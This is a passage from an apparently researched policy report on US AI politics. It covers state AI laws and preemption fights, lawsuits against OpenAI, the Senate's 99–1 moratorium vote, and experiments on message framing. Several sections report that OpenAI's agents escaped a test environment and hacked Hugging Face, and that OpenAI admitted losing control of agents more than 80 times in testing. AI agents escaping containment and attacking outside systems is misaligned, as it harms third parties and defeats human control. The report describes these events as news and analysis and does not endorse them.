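| People | Two of the center's staff as incorporators; Kremer recruited after the center asked for names | Kremer as chair, with advisers and staff largely from Trump's campaigns and movement |
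| Ideas | Extinction, jobs and corporate power | Mandatory testing, then local control of data centers |
| Coordination | Planning with the center since summer 2025 | A joint letter with people from two AI safety groups |
| Self-identification | Nonpartisan | Conservative and "America First" |

Humans First started with help from the Center for AI Safety, which has links to effective altruism but now disowns the movement. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the center's loan to Humans First came from its old Open Philanthropy grants. It is much clearer that the center helped plan, staff and finance the launch, so Humans First's connection to AI safety doesn't depend on its link to effective altruism.

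The group only partly fits the definition of astroturf. Its organizers told reporters about the center in March, so they weren't keeping the incubation secret, although someone who came to a town hall after reading the website wouldn't have known about it. The undisclosed size of the loan and the silence about other donors now support the charge of astroturfing better than the incorporation papers do.

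The supporters' views are mostly authentic. Allen published a book against transhumanism in 2023, Hawley's fight with the platforms began even earlier, and the ministers wrote to Trump before Humans First existed. Schachtel concedes that Bannon's and Beck's views may be genuine and says that the coalition's architects "harvested" them. If so, the voters they speak for hold real opinions, and a lawmaker has reason to take them seriously regardless of who organized the coalition.

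Kremer is a less certain case, because she came to AI late and by invitation. She says that stories about chatbots manipulating children drew her in, and she has been angry at the social media companies for years. She is also asking a president she has supported since 2016 to change course, which hurts her standing with the people whose approval she values most. The 1966 experiment with the convicted criminal suggests this should make her more persuasive.

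Humans First hasn't yet won over the White House. Someone familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence" there, and that conservative outlets were disavowing it (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). By September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, 2026). The group's origins gave Sacks an easy way to attack it, but he and his colleagues already opposed mandatory approval of AI models, so they would have had that reason to turn Kremer away even if she had founded Humans First alone.

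## State attorneys general and governors

Humans First could only ask the White House to act, but a state attorney general can take an AI company to court without White House approval. Attorneys general are their states' chief lawyers, and voters in 43 states elect them. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Attorneys general had already used these laws against tobacco companies, opioid makers and social media platforms, which made AI companies an obvious next target.

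These officials had reasons to fight the moratorium whatever they thought about extinction. An attorney general who enforces a law on deepfakes would lose part of the job if Congress forbade enforcement, and the governor who signed that law would lose an achievement. Voters are also much more likely to complain to them about scams that use cloned voices than about humans losing control of AI.

State officials object to federal preemption on other subjects too. In 2022 ten attorneys general, all Democrats, urged Congress not to let a federal privacy law override stronger state laws. Many Republicans joined them in opposing preemption on AI.

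### The letters of 2025

On May 16, 2025, days after the moratorium appeared in a House budget bill, 40 attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, wrote to Congress to oppose it. They complained that Congress would wipe out state protections without replacing them. They cited laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, spam calls and chatbots that don't disclose what they are.

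Republican governors from 17 states followed on June 27, 2025, four days before the Senate vote. They praised the rest of President Trump's budget bill but asked congressional leaders to remove this provision. They cited Arkansas's laws on copyright, the use of a person's likeness, and sexually explicit AI images of real people, "especially children". They also cited Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when someone is dealing with AI, and said they expected AI to change people's jobs. Their main objection was that the provision would take away the states' power without a public debate, which they called "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned".

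Congress considered preemption again that autumn, and on November 25 the attorneys general sent another letter. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) lists the signatories, who were 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and the attorneys general of three territories. Colorado's Democratic attorney general made his case in a separate letter (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Arkansas and Virginia, whose Republican attorneys general had signed in May, were not on the list. Trump had publicly backed preemption a week earlier, which may have made signing more awkward for Republicans.

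The association's summary names six kinds of state law worth protecting. Five deal with deepfakes, deception, spam, disclosure or stolen identities, and the sixth deals with rents. The governors' letter mentions children in one phrase, but they received much more attention in November. By then Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI, and his father had testified in the Senate. The attorneys general wrote that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots were driving people into mental illness, suicide and violence, according to the Morristown Minute, a local news site in New Jersey.

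All three groups of signatories defended the states' authority and wanted protection against fake images of real people. None mentioned extinction, engineered pandemics or a loss of human control. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) quotes the November signatories warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, but the consequences they described were scams and harm done by chatbots.

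Some officials treated federalism as reason enough to oppose preemption. Raúl Labrador, Idaho's Republican attorney general, said he would "never support the federal government telling a state" how to protect its citizens within the Constitution (Idaho Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach*, 2025). Someone with that view would oppose preemption even if AI posed little danger.

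In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that they threatened civil and criminal prosecution if the companies didn't adopt adequate safeguards against delusional outputs and harmful conversations with children.

### Sanders, Cox and DeSantis

Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the governors' letter, had been Trump's press secretary, which made it hard to dismiss her as an opponent of his agenda. She also kept her objection narrow. Pluribus News reported in *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* (2025) that she wanted states to curb AI's "worst excesses while also encouraging its growth". None of the Arkansas laws she was defending would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

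Spencer Cox of Utah also signed, and he had done more than Sanders to build a system of AI regulation. A 2024 Utah law requires some businesses to disclose their use of AI and created a state office that can relax rules for companies while they test new products. A 2025 law restricts chatbots that offer mental health support. Cox wants what he calls "pro-human" AI, which serves people and doesn't manipulate them.

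The Utah proposal closest to AI safety came from a legislator, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had spent five years at Google. In 2026 he proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans. The White House told Utah's senate leaders that it categorically opposed the bill, and it didn't pass.

Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign the June letter, but he later became the most combative of the three. He had run against Trump for the 2024 nomination, so he had less of a relationship with him to protect. He has urged people to reject the transhumanist idea that AI will supplant humans, an objection he shares with Joe Allen of Humans First.

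In December 2025 DeSantis proposed an AI Bill of Rights for Florida. It would have given parents control over their children's use of chatbots, required companies to tell people when they were talking to AI, and banned the use of someone's likeness without consent. It would also have stopped companies from offering AI as a licensed therapist and kept government agencies from using Chinese AI tools. The state senate passed a version by 35 to 2 in March 2026, but the house never voted on it before the regular session ended, even though DeSantis's fellow Republicans hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers. The house speaker, Daniel Perez, thought the federal government should set AI rules.

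Humans First toured Florida in support of the bill that March, but DeSantis had proposed it three months earlier, with his own text and for his own reasons. Although DeSantis talks about AI supplanting humans, his bill, like the laws Sanders and Cox signed, dealt mainly with how people use AI products and did not restrict which models developers could train.

### Florida sues OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier, DeSantis's former chief of staff, made Florida the first state to sue OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that his office had already opened a criminal investigation after a shooting linked to ChatGPT killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says the chatbot only provided factual information.

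The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally and has ten counts. To win on the central claim, deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI made statements about ChatGPT's safety that were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. That is easier than proving that the chatbot caused a particular death, as a bereaved family has to do. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the total penalty could reach $100 million.

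The other counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. One way to prove defective design is to show that a product's risks outweigh its benefits. Uthmeier's lawyers list human extinction among those risks because OpenAI and Altman have themselves talked about it, so Florida does not have to prove that AI could kill everyone. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

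The lawyers then turn to what they call the more immediate dangers, such as advice on self-harm and cognitive decline among teenagers. The court orders Florida seeks also concern those dangers. They would require OpenAI to warn users about risks, stop misrepresenting them, and get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Florida doesn't ask for limits on the models OpenAI develops.

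### Nine more states

Seven weeks later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and state officials began asking for more. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a coalition of 15 states that wanted an explanation. In August Alabama opened a consumer-protection investigation of the company. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that a group of states had written to OpenAI, telling it to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could run them safely. AI safety groups had been making similar demands for years.

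On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer. Like Florida, they rely mainly on consumer-protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust, that ChatGPT fed delusions and helped users plan violence, and that the company misled the public about its safety.

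Platformer traces the strategy to the states' cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every state for $18 billion, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Meta, however, never faced claims about rogue agents. Idaho accused OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", less than a year after Labrador had defended state AI laws on grounds of federalism. Platformer, citing Reuters, reports that the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Few people in AI safety would say that anyone can ensure this today, so a court that granted the request in full might stop OpenAI from developing such models at all.

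California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also quotes current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

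Bonta presents this danger as ordinary corporate carelessness. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. A judge can follow that argument without a theory of superintelligence.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted state policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It told the Associated Press that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. It said California was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports since the hack. Platformer expects OpenAI to also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's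 words and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

### Independent officials with borrowed evidence

In 2025 the state officials acted independently of AI safety groups, but their interests overlapped. The officials wanted to keep their powers and protect residents from harms that were already happening, and the groups wanted states to be free to regulate frontier developers.

By late 2026 some of the same officials were making AI safety's central claim, that developers could lose control of their models. The hack is the simplest explanation for this change. Before the hack, Florida mentioned extinction but asked for warnings and privacy rules, while the states that sued afterward asked for limits on development. AI safety advocates had described this kind of failure for years, which probably helped lawyers understand the hack quickly, but the attorneys general may have needed an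 actual victim to build a case.

They are tied to the movement mainly by the evidence they cite. Uthmeier's lawyers cite LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, as the source for a deposition by OpenAI's former chief scientist, and the Future of Life Institute as the source for Altman's remark about the end of the world. They rely on Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two former OpenAI directors with links to effective altruism, as witnesses to Altman's dishonesty. They also describe "effective altruists" as people who believe that humanity should come before AI and whom Altman worked against after his firing.

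That description is sympathetic for a Republican attorney general, given that members of the Trump administration had already attacked the movement. The stigma evidently didn't stop Florida's lawyers from using the movement's evidence, though lawyers will quote almost any source that helps their case.

The officials' interests could still diverge from those of AI safety advocates in a settlement. The Meta agreement produced money and child-safety features. An attorney general might drop the demand about self-improving models to get the same from OpenAI, since that would be a popular victory.

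Deception law is also poorly suited to making AI safer, because it punishes companies for failing to match their words, and OpenAI could fix that by promising less instead of testing its models better. Florida's use of Altman's warnings also gives executives another reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, when AI safety advocates want them to speak openly. Public nuisance law avoids part of this problem because a company can endanger the public without misleading anyone. But judges have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had stretched the law too far.

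## What the 99–1 Senate vote shows

California, New York and Illinois could pass laws on frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026 because Congress hadn't taken that power away from them, though it nearly did. Early on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The previous morning, most people following the bill had expected the moratorium to survive.

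### A ban tied to broadband money

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in May 2024. A year later House Republicans put a ten-year version into the budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said two weeks later that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Brett Guthrie, whose committee had added it, admitted that he hadn't done enough to explain the idea to fellow Republicans.

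Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The bill would offer states another $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure, and a state that took any of it would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state that broke that condition could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program.

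The condition put the most pressure on the states least likely to regulate AI. By Obsolete's figures, Montana's share of the broadband program equals 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equals 0.3 percent. The new money would have averaged about $10 million a state, so California and New York might have turned it down and kept regulating frontier developers. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, doubted that states would have a real choice. She argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the commerce secretary could withhold a state's older funds until it accepted the new ones.

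By late June the moratorium's opponents included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had joined them, as had the attorneys general and Republican governors who wrote to Congress. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter in which Megan Garcia told lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products". Country musicians wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice.

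AI safety groups also worked against the moratorium, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for rules on AI and is run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as supporters. Not everyone in the industry supported it; Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "far too blunt an instrument".

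### The deal lasts a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium throughout the Senate debate. On June 18 she held a briefing against it with Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported. A week later she wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to take it out of the bill. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed the letter too.

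On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that she also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

The exemptions were weaker than they looked because they spared a law only if it was "generally applicable" and dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" (Congressional Record, 2025). A state law written specifically about chatbots or cloned voices might fail the first condition, and a company could use the second to challenge almost any law in court. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis of these problems that same night, and advocacy groups brought it to Senate leaders'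 attention on Monday. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) describes a letter from 140 organizations, including Encode and Common Sense Media, that made a similar argument.

Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, didn't like the deal either. According to Nguyen's Verge article, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis phoned Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. that Monday to ask for the first hour of *War Room*, and told him the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon then called Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she backed out. By Davis's count, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times that day, or about 170 times per Republican senator if every message went to a Republican.

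Davis also advised Trump by text to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". But Trump never said so in public, which left Republican senators unable to cite his support to defend an unpopular vote.

At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she couldn't accept the provision, because it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the whole moratorium. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on. Cruz withdrew the compromise, and the Senate voted sometime after 4 a.m.

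### Four votes

Cruz told the Senate that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter and suggested a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz then voted against his own plan, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's loudest supporters, says that Republican leaders had wanted a 100–0 vote. In his account, the real margin was very close, but the leaders knew they had lost and wanted to reunite their party before the vote on the whole budget bill. Chilson has an interest in making the defeat look small, but *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, by the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts his account even though Mowshowitz was glad the moratorium failed. The budget bill passed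 51–50 with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it.

Even Tillis's lone vote to keep the moratorium is hard to interpret. Someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that it may have been a mistake. Mowshowitz thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, but the Congressional Record shows him supporting one on teachers' expenses earlier in the same session.

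Opponents of the moratorium needed only 51 votes to remove it, since an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. All 47 senators in the Democratic caucus were expected to vote against the moratorium, so the opponents needed four Republicans. That same night, an amendment to strike a private-school scholarship program from the bill failed 50 to 50 because only three Republicans joined the Democrats.

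IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Blackburn was one of four Republicans who had openly opposed the moratorium since the Senate took it up. Woolf names Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Republicans who rebelled. If those were the other three, Cruz's deal with Blackburn cut the opposition to 50 votes, one short of a majority, and her return brought it back to 51. Nguyen doesn't count Johnson, so in her version Blackburn's return only tied the count and Collins broke the tie. A few other Republicans had doubts, including Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, but neither had committed to vote against the moratorium.

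A bare majority for removing the moratorium might not have kept it out of the bill. Opponents told Obsolete they feared that Thune would put it back through a last package of amendments, which usually gets a party-line vote. To prevent that, some Republicans had to care enough to endanger the whole bill. Collins, Paul and Tillis voted against the bill anyway, so either Blackburn or Hawley could have defeated it alone.

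### Four explanations

The question is therefore why a handful of Republicans opposed the moratorium, and especially why Blackburn accepted a deal on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday. The usual explanations make different predictions about what these senators would say and what they would settle for.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI safety advocacy through new messengers | Senators cite dangerous models or loss of control, and reject any deal that blocks state rules on frontier developers |
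| Child-safety and creator interests | Senators accept a deal that protects children and artists, and leave if the protection proves weak |
| Federalism | Senators reject any ban on state laws, whatever it exempts |
| Faults of the bill and its procedure | Senators object to the broadband condition, the budget bill or the lack of federal rules, and would accept a better version |

Blackburn's deal is strong evidence against the first explanation. She agreed to terms that would have suspended state laws on frontier developers for five years in any state that took the money. In her floor speech she talked about children, entertainers, broadcasters, podcasters and authors, and about Congress's failure to pass laws on privacy and deepfakes, but she did not mention catastrophe.

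Cantwell didn't either. After the vote she said states could keep fighting robocalls and deepfakes. Her committee's long list of laws and bills at risk goes back to a 1981 Arkansas rule on automatic telephone dialing but leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which both chambers of the state legislature had passed earlier that month.

Fear of uncontrollable AI was more visible among the activists and in the House. Two weeks before the vote, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) described alarm on the right, including from Bannon, about AI that could improve itself beyond anyone's control. Greene refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Such fears may have made Bannon work harder, but he and Davis told their audience to denounce an "amnesty" for big technology companies. Davis opposed it over copyright, harm to children and the treatment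 of conservatives.

AI safety groups may still have affected the outcome by showing that the deal wouldn't do what Blackburn wanted. IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes her reversal to the letter about the "undue or disproportionate burden" language, which Cruz refused to remove. LawAI had published the same objection the night before. LawAI began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, which applied longtermist ideas to law, and has received funding from Open Philanthropy. So one of the most useful contributions to the campaign came from an organization with old, direct ties to effective altruism. Those ties evidently did no damage, perhaps because the argument was about the bill's wording and reached senators through groups such as Common Sense.

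The campaigners' own accounts are less reliable, since all of them benefit from having won. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (MacKenzie), ARI says it helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators and gathered over 25,000 petitions. Those numbers show effort, but not which senators it moved. Carson's explanation in the same statement is more revealing, because he had every reason to credit concern about advanced AI if he thought it had won the vote. He thinks the idea failed partly because it threatened so many laws that voters cared about, such as those on children's safety, artists, consumer protection and transparency.

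Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's lobbyist, told The Verge that events went basically as Davis and Bannon described them. His account is more believable because he was crediting others, although his institute wanted Bannon as an ally and had a reason to flatter him. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. According to StateScoop, she declined to tell Politico why the deal fell apart, so her public statement is her only explanation.

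Child safety and creators' rights explain her behavior best. She made a deal with Cruz when she thought the exemptions protected both, and backed out when she learned that they might not. In Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), a lobbyist says that breaking her word to Cruz stopped whatever momentum the Kids Online Safety Act still had. She probably wouldn't have accepted that setback for an issue she didn't care about, though she could also have backed out because she feared Bannon's audience.

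Transformer concludes that the vote was more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and that a moratorium limited to laws like California's SB 1047 would probably have passed. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, so the publication had no obvious motive to play down the movement's win. Its prediction seems reasonable to me, because a narrower moratorium would have given Blackburn little to object to and might also have split the Democrats. Prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

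Federalism fits Blackburn less well but explains some of her colleagues. Johnson wanted to let states experiment. Hawley had made a similar argument in May, although he was also fighting the companies themselves, and Thierer blamed his defeat on "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans. Blackburn praised the states as well, but she had been willing to suspend many of their laws for five years. She also said that states should be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she objected to the order in which Congress was doing things, not to preemption itself. (She may have had a more personal interest in states' powers. Five weeks after the vote she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee.)

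The last explanation is right about the missing federal rules. Congress had often replaced state laws with a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990, but it had almost never blocked them without putting anything in their place. In her speech, Blackburn mainly argued that the states had acted where Congress hadn't. The broadband condition also backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Groups warned that states might lose their share of the full $42 billion, which gave rural Republicans a local reason to object.

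But reconciliation also gave the moratorium its best chance. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes, so Democrats could have blocked it without Blackburn. Under reconciliation her vote was decisive, and she was moved mostly by concern for children and musicians. AI safety groups helped her see that the deal didn't protect them.

### The defense bill and the executive order

That November, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill, and this time Trump backed the idea openly. UnHerd (2025) describes an opposition that included progressive Democrats, Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill wasn't the right place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

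The second attempt, through the defense bill, had the president's public support and didn't need a budget maneuver, so it should have gone better if Cruz's procedure had been the main problem in July. Its failure suggests that opposition to preemption was about more than procedure. It is weaker evidence about the other explanations, because the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, Republicans still hadn't agreed on federal rules to replace the state laws, and concern for children had grown since the summer.

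On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on threats. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money, the same pressure Cruz had tried to apply.

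The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt some, including those on child safety. It did not list laws on catastrophic risk among the exemptions. A draft of the order that leaked in November had gone further, criticizing California's SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe. After two defeats in Congress, the White House evidently thought it had to exempt child safety laws but not laws regulating frontier developers.

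Blackburn offered her own national framework that month, and Davis and Bannon endorsed it. They had helped defeat the moratorium, so their support is further evidence that they objected to the moratorium's terms more than to federal rules in general. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they praise the framework for protecting "children, conservatives, communities, and creators". Communities had been added to the list since July, probably because of data centers. The framework would make data center operators pay for the power and water infrastructure they need.

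The order didn't stop New York and Illinois, which both adopted their laws on frontier developers after Trump signed it. White House pressure worked better on Republican legislatures, such as Utah's. In May 2026 most of Trump's advisers still wanted to override most state AI laws, according to Axios, but Congress had not passed a law to do so by early December.

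## Experiments on messengers and frames

Marsha Blackburn gave up her deal with Ted Cruz after advocates argued that it left children and musicians unprotected. Her reversal suggests that a message's subject can matter more than its messenger, but we can't tell from one senator's decision how much each counted. Researchers can separate the two with experiments. They can show randomly chosen people the same text attributed to different messengers, or keep the messenger and change the frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction.

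Polls record what people already think, so they don't test whether a different messenger or frame would change their minds. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, and researchers have run a handful of experiments on frames. No published experiment appears to have varied only who delivers a warning about AI. The case for new messengers therefore rests on episodes like Blackburn's and on experiments about other topics.

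### Few Americans know what effective altruism is

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for its report *Wave 2 of Pulse*. 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but Rethink Priorities estimated that only 1 to 2% really had, and about 1% by a stricter standard. People often claim to recognize things they don't. In an earlier survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

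Surveys that simply ask people whether they are familiar with the movement get much higher numbers. In YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth*, 28% said yes, 52% said no and 20% weren't sure. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a post from around the time of Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, notes that YouGov's respondents were overwhelmingly positive about the movement even after FTX collapsed. Most of them were probably reacting to the pleasant sound of the words "effective altruism". Too few people know the movement for an ordinary poll to measure their opinion of it well. A sample of 5,600 would include between 55 and 110 of them, too few to compare Republicans with Democrats reliably.

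Few ordinary voters know the name "effective altruism", so a pastor or YouTuber gains almost nothing with them just by having no link to it. A survey of the general public also reaches hardly any of the people in Washington and Silicon Valley who know the name.

### What people say worries them

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the Raine family sued OpenAI, parents testified in the Senate, and AI models improved a great deal, so the polls don't show how much of the change any messenger caused.

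Polls are also a poor guide to which frame to use. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants more of the public to engage with AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But it also notes that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so by this measure catastrophe worries about as many people as unemployment does.

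People can easily tell a pollster that something concerns them, even if other problems matter more to them. When Seismic asked which problems mattered most, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator is unlikely to lose a seat for ignoring a concern that ranks that low.

Some message tests also measure something other than support for a policy. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research that tied AI to the cost of living. According to its last slide, the survey was meant to find out which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". Technology companies help fund ITIF, but the criticism is fair, because a message can win votes for a party without increasing support for testing frontier models.

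### Eighteen messages

Seismic ran its experiment on frames in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The 1,063 participants each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. Each person saw a given message about three times on average, usually alongside different messages.

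Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children came next and scored similarly to one another, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of the six themes.

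Trippenbach and colleagues belong to the AI safety community and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result is more believable because they would presumably have been pleased to find that the same warnings worked on everyone else.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember the Second World War.

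The ranking only compares the six themes with one another, so the theme that came last could still have persuaded people. Seismic asked people which of the 18 messages would make them more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it didn't check whether anyone did, and it didn't measure opinions before and after people read the messages. Its focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

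Messages about an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, which would also be a catastrophe, beat those about inequality and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So the result also doesn't show that catastrophe is a bad subject. People may be put off more by how abstract a threat is than by how large it is. If so, the test is already somewhat out of date. Nine months after it took place, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real case of AI escaping control, though nobody died.

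Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that begins with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face hack, and only then turns to catastrophe. The story ends with remedies, including government tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Engagious reports that this sequence works with men and women of both ideologies. Since people reacted to the whole story, it's hard to know which part persuaded them. If this order works, campaigners can talk about both harm to children and extinction instead of choosing between them.

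### Extinction and the people who hear it out

Three studies suggest that reading about extinction makes people more worried. If people shut out talk of death, such reading should leave their views unchanged or make them less worried.

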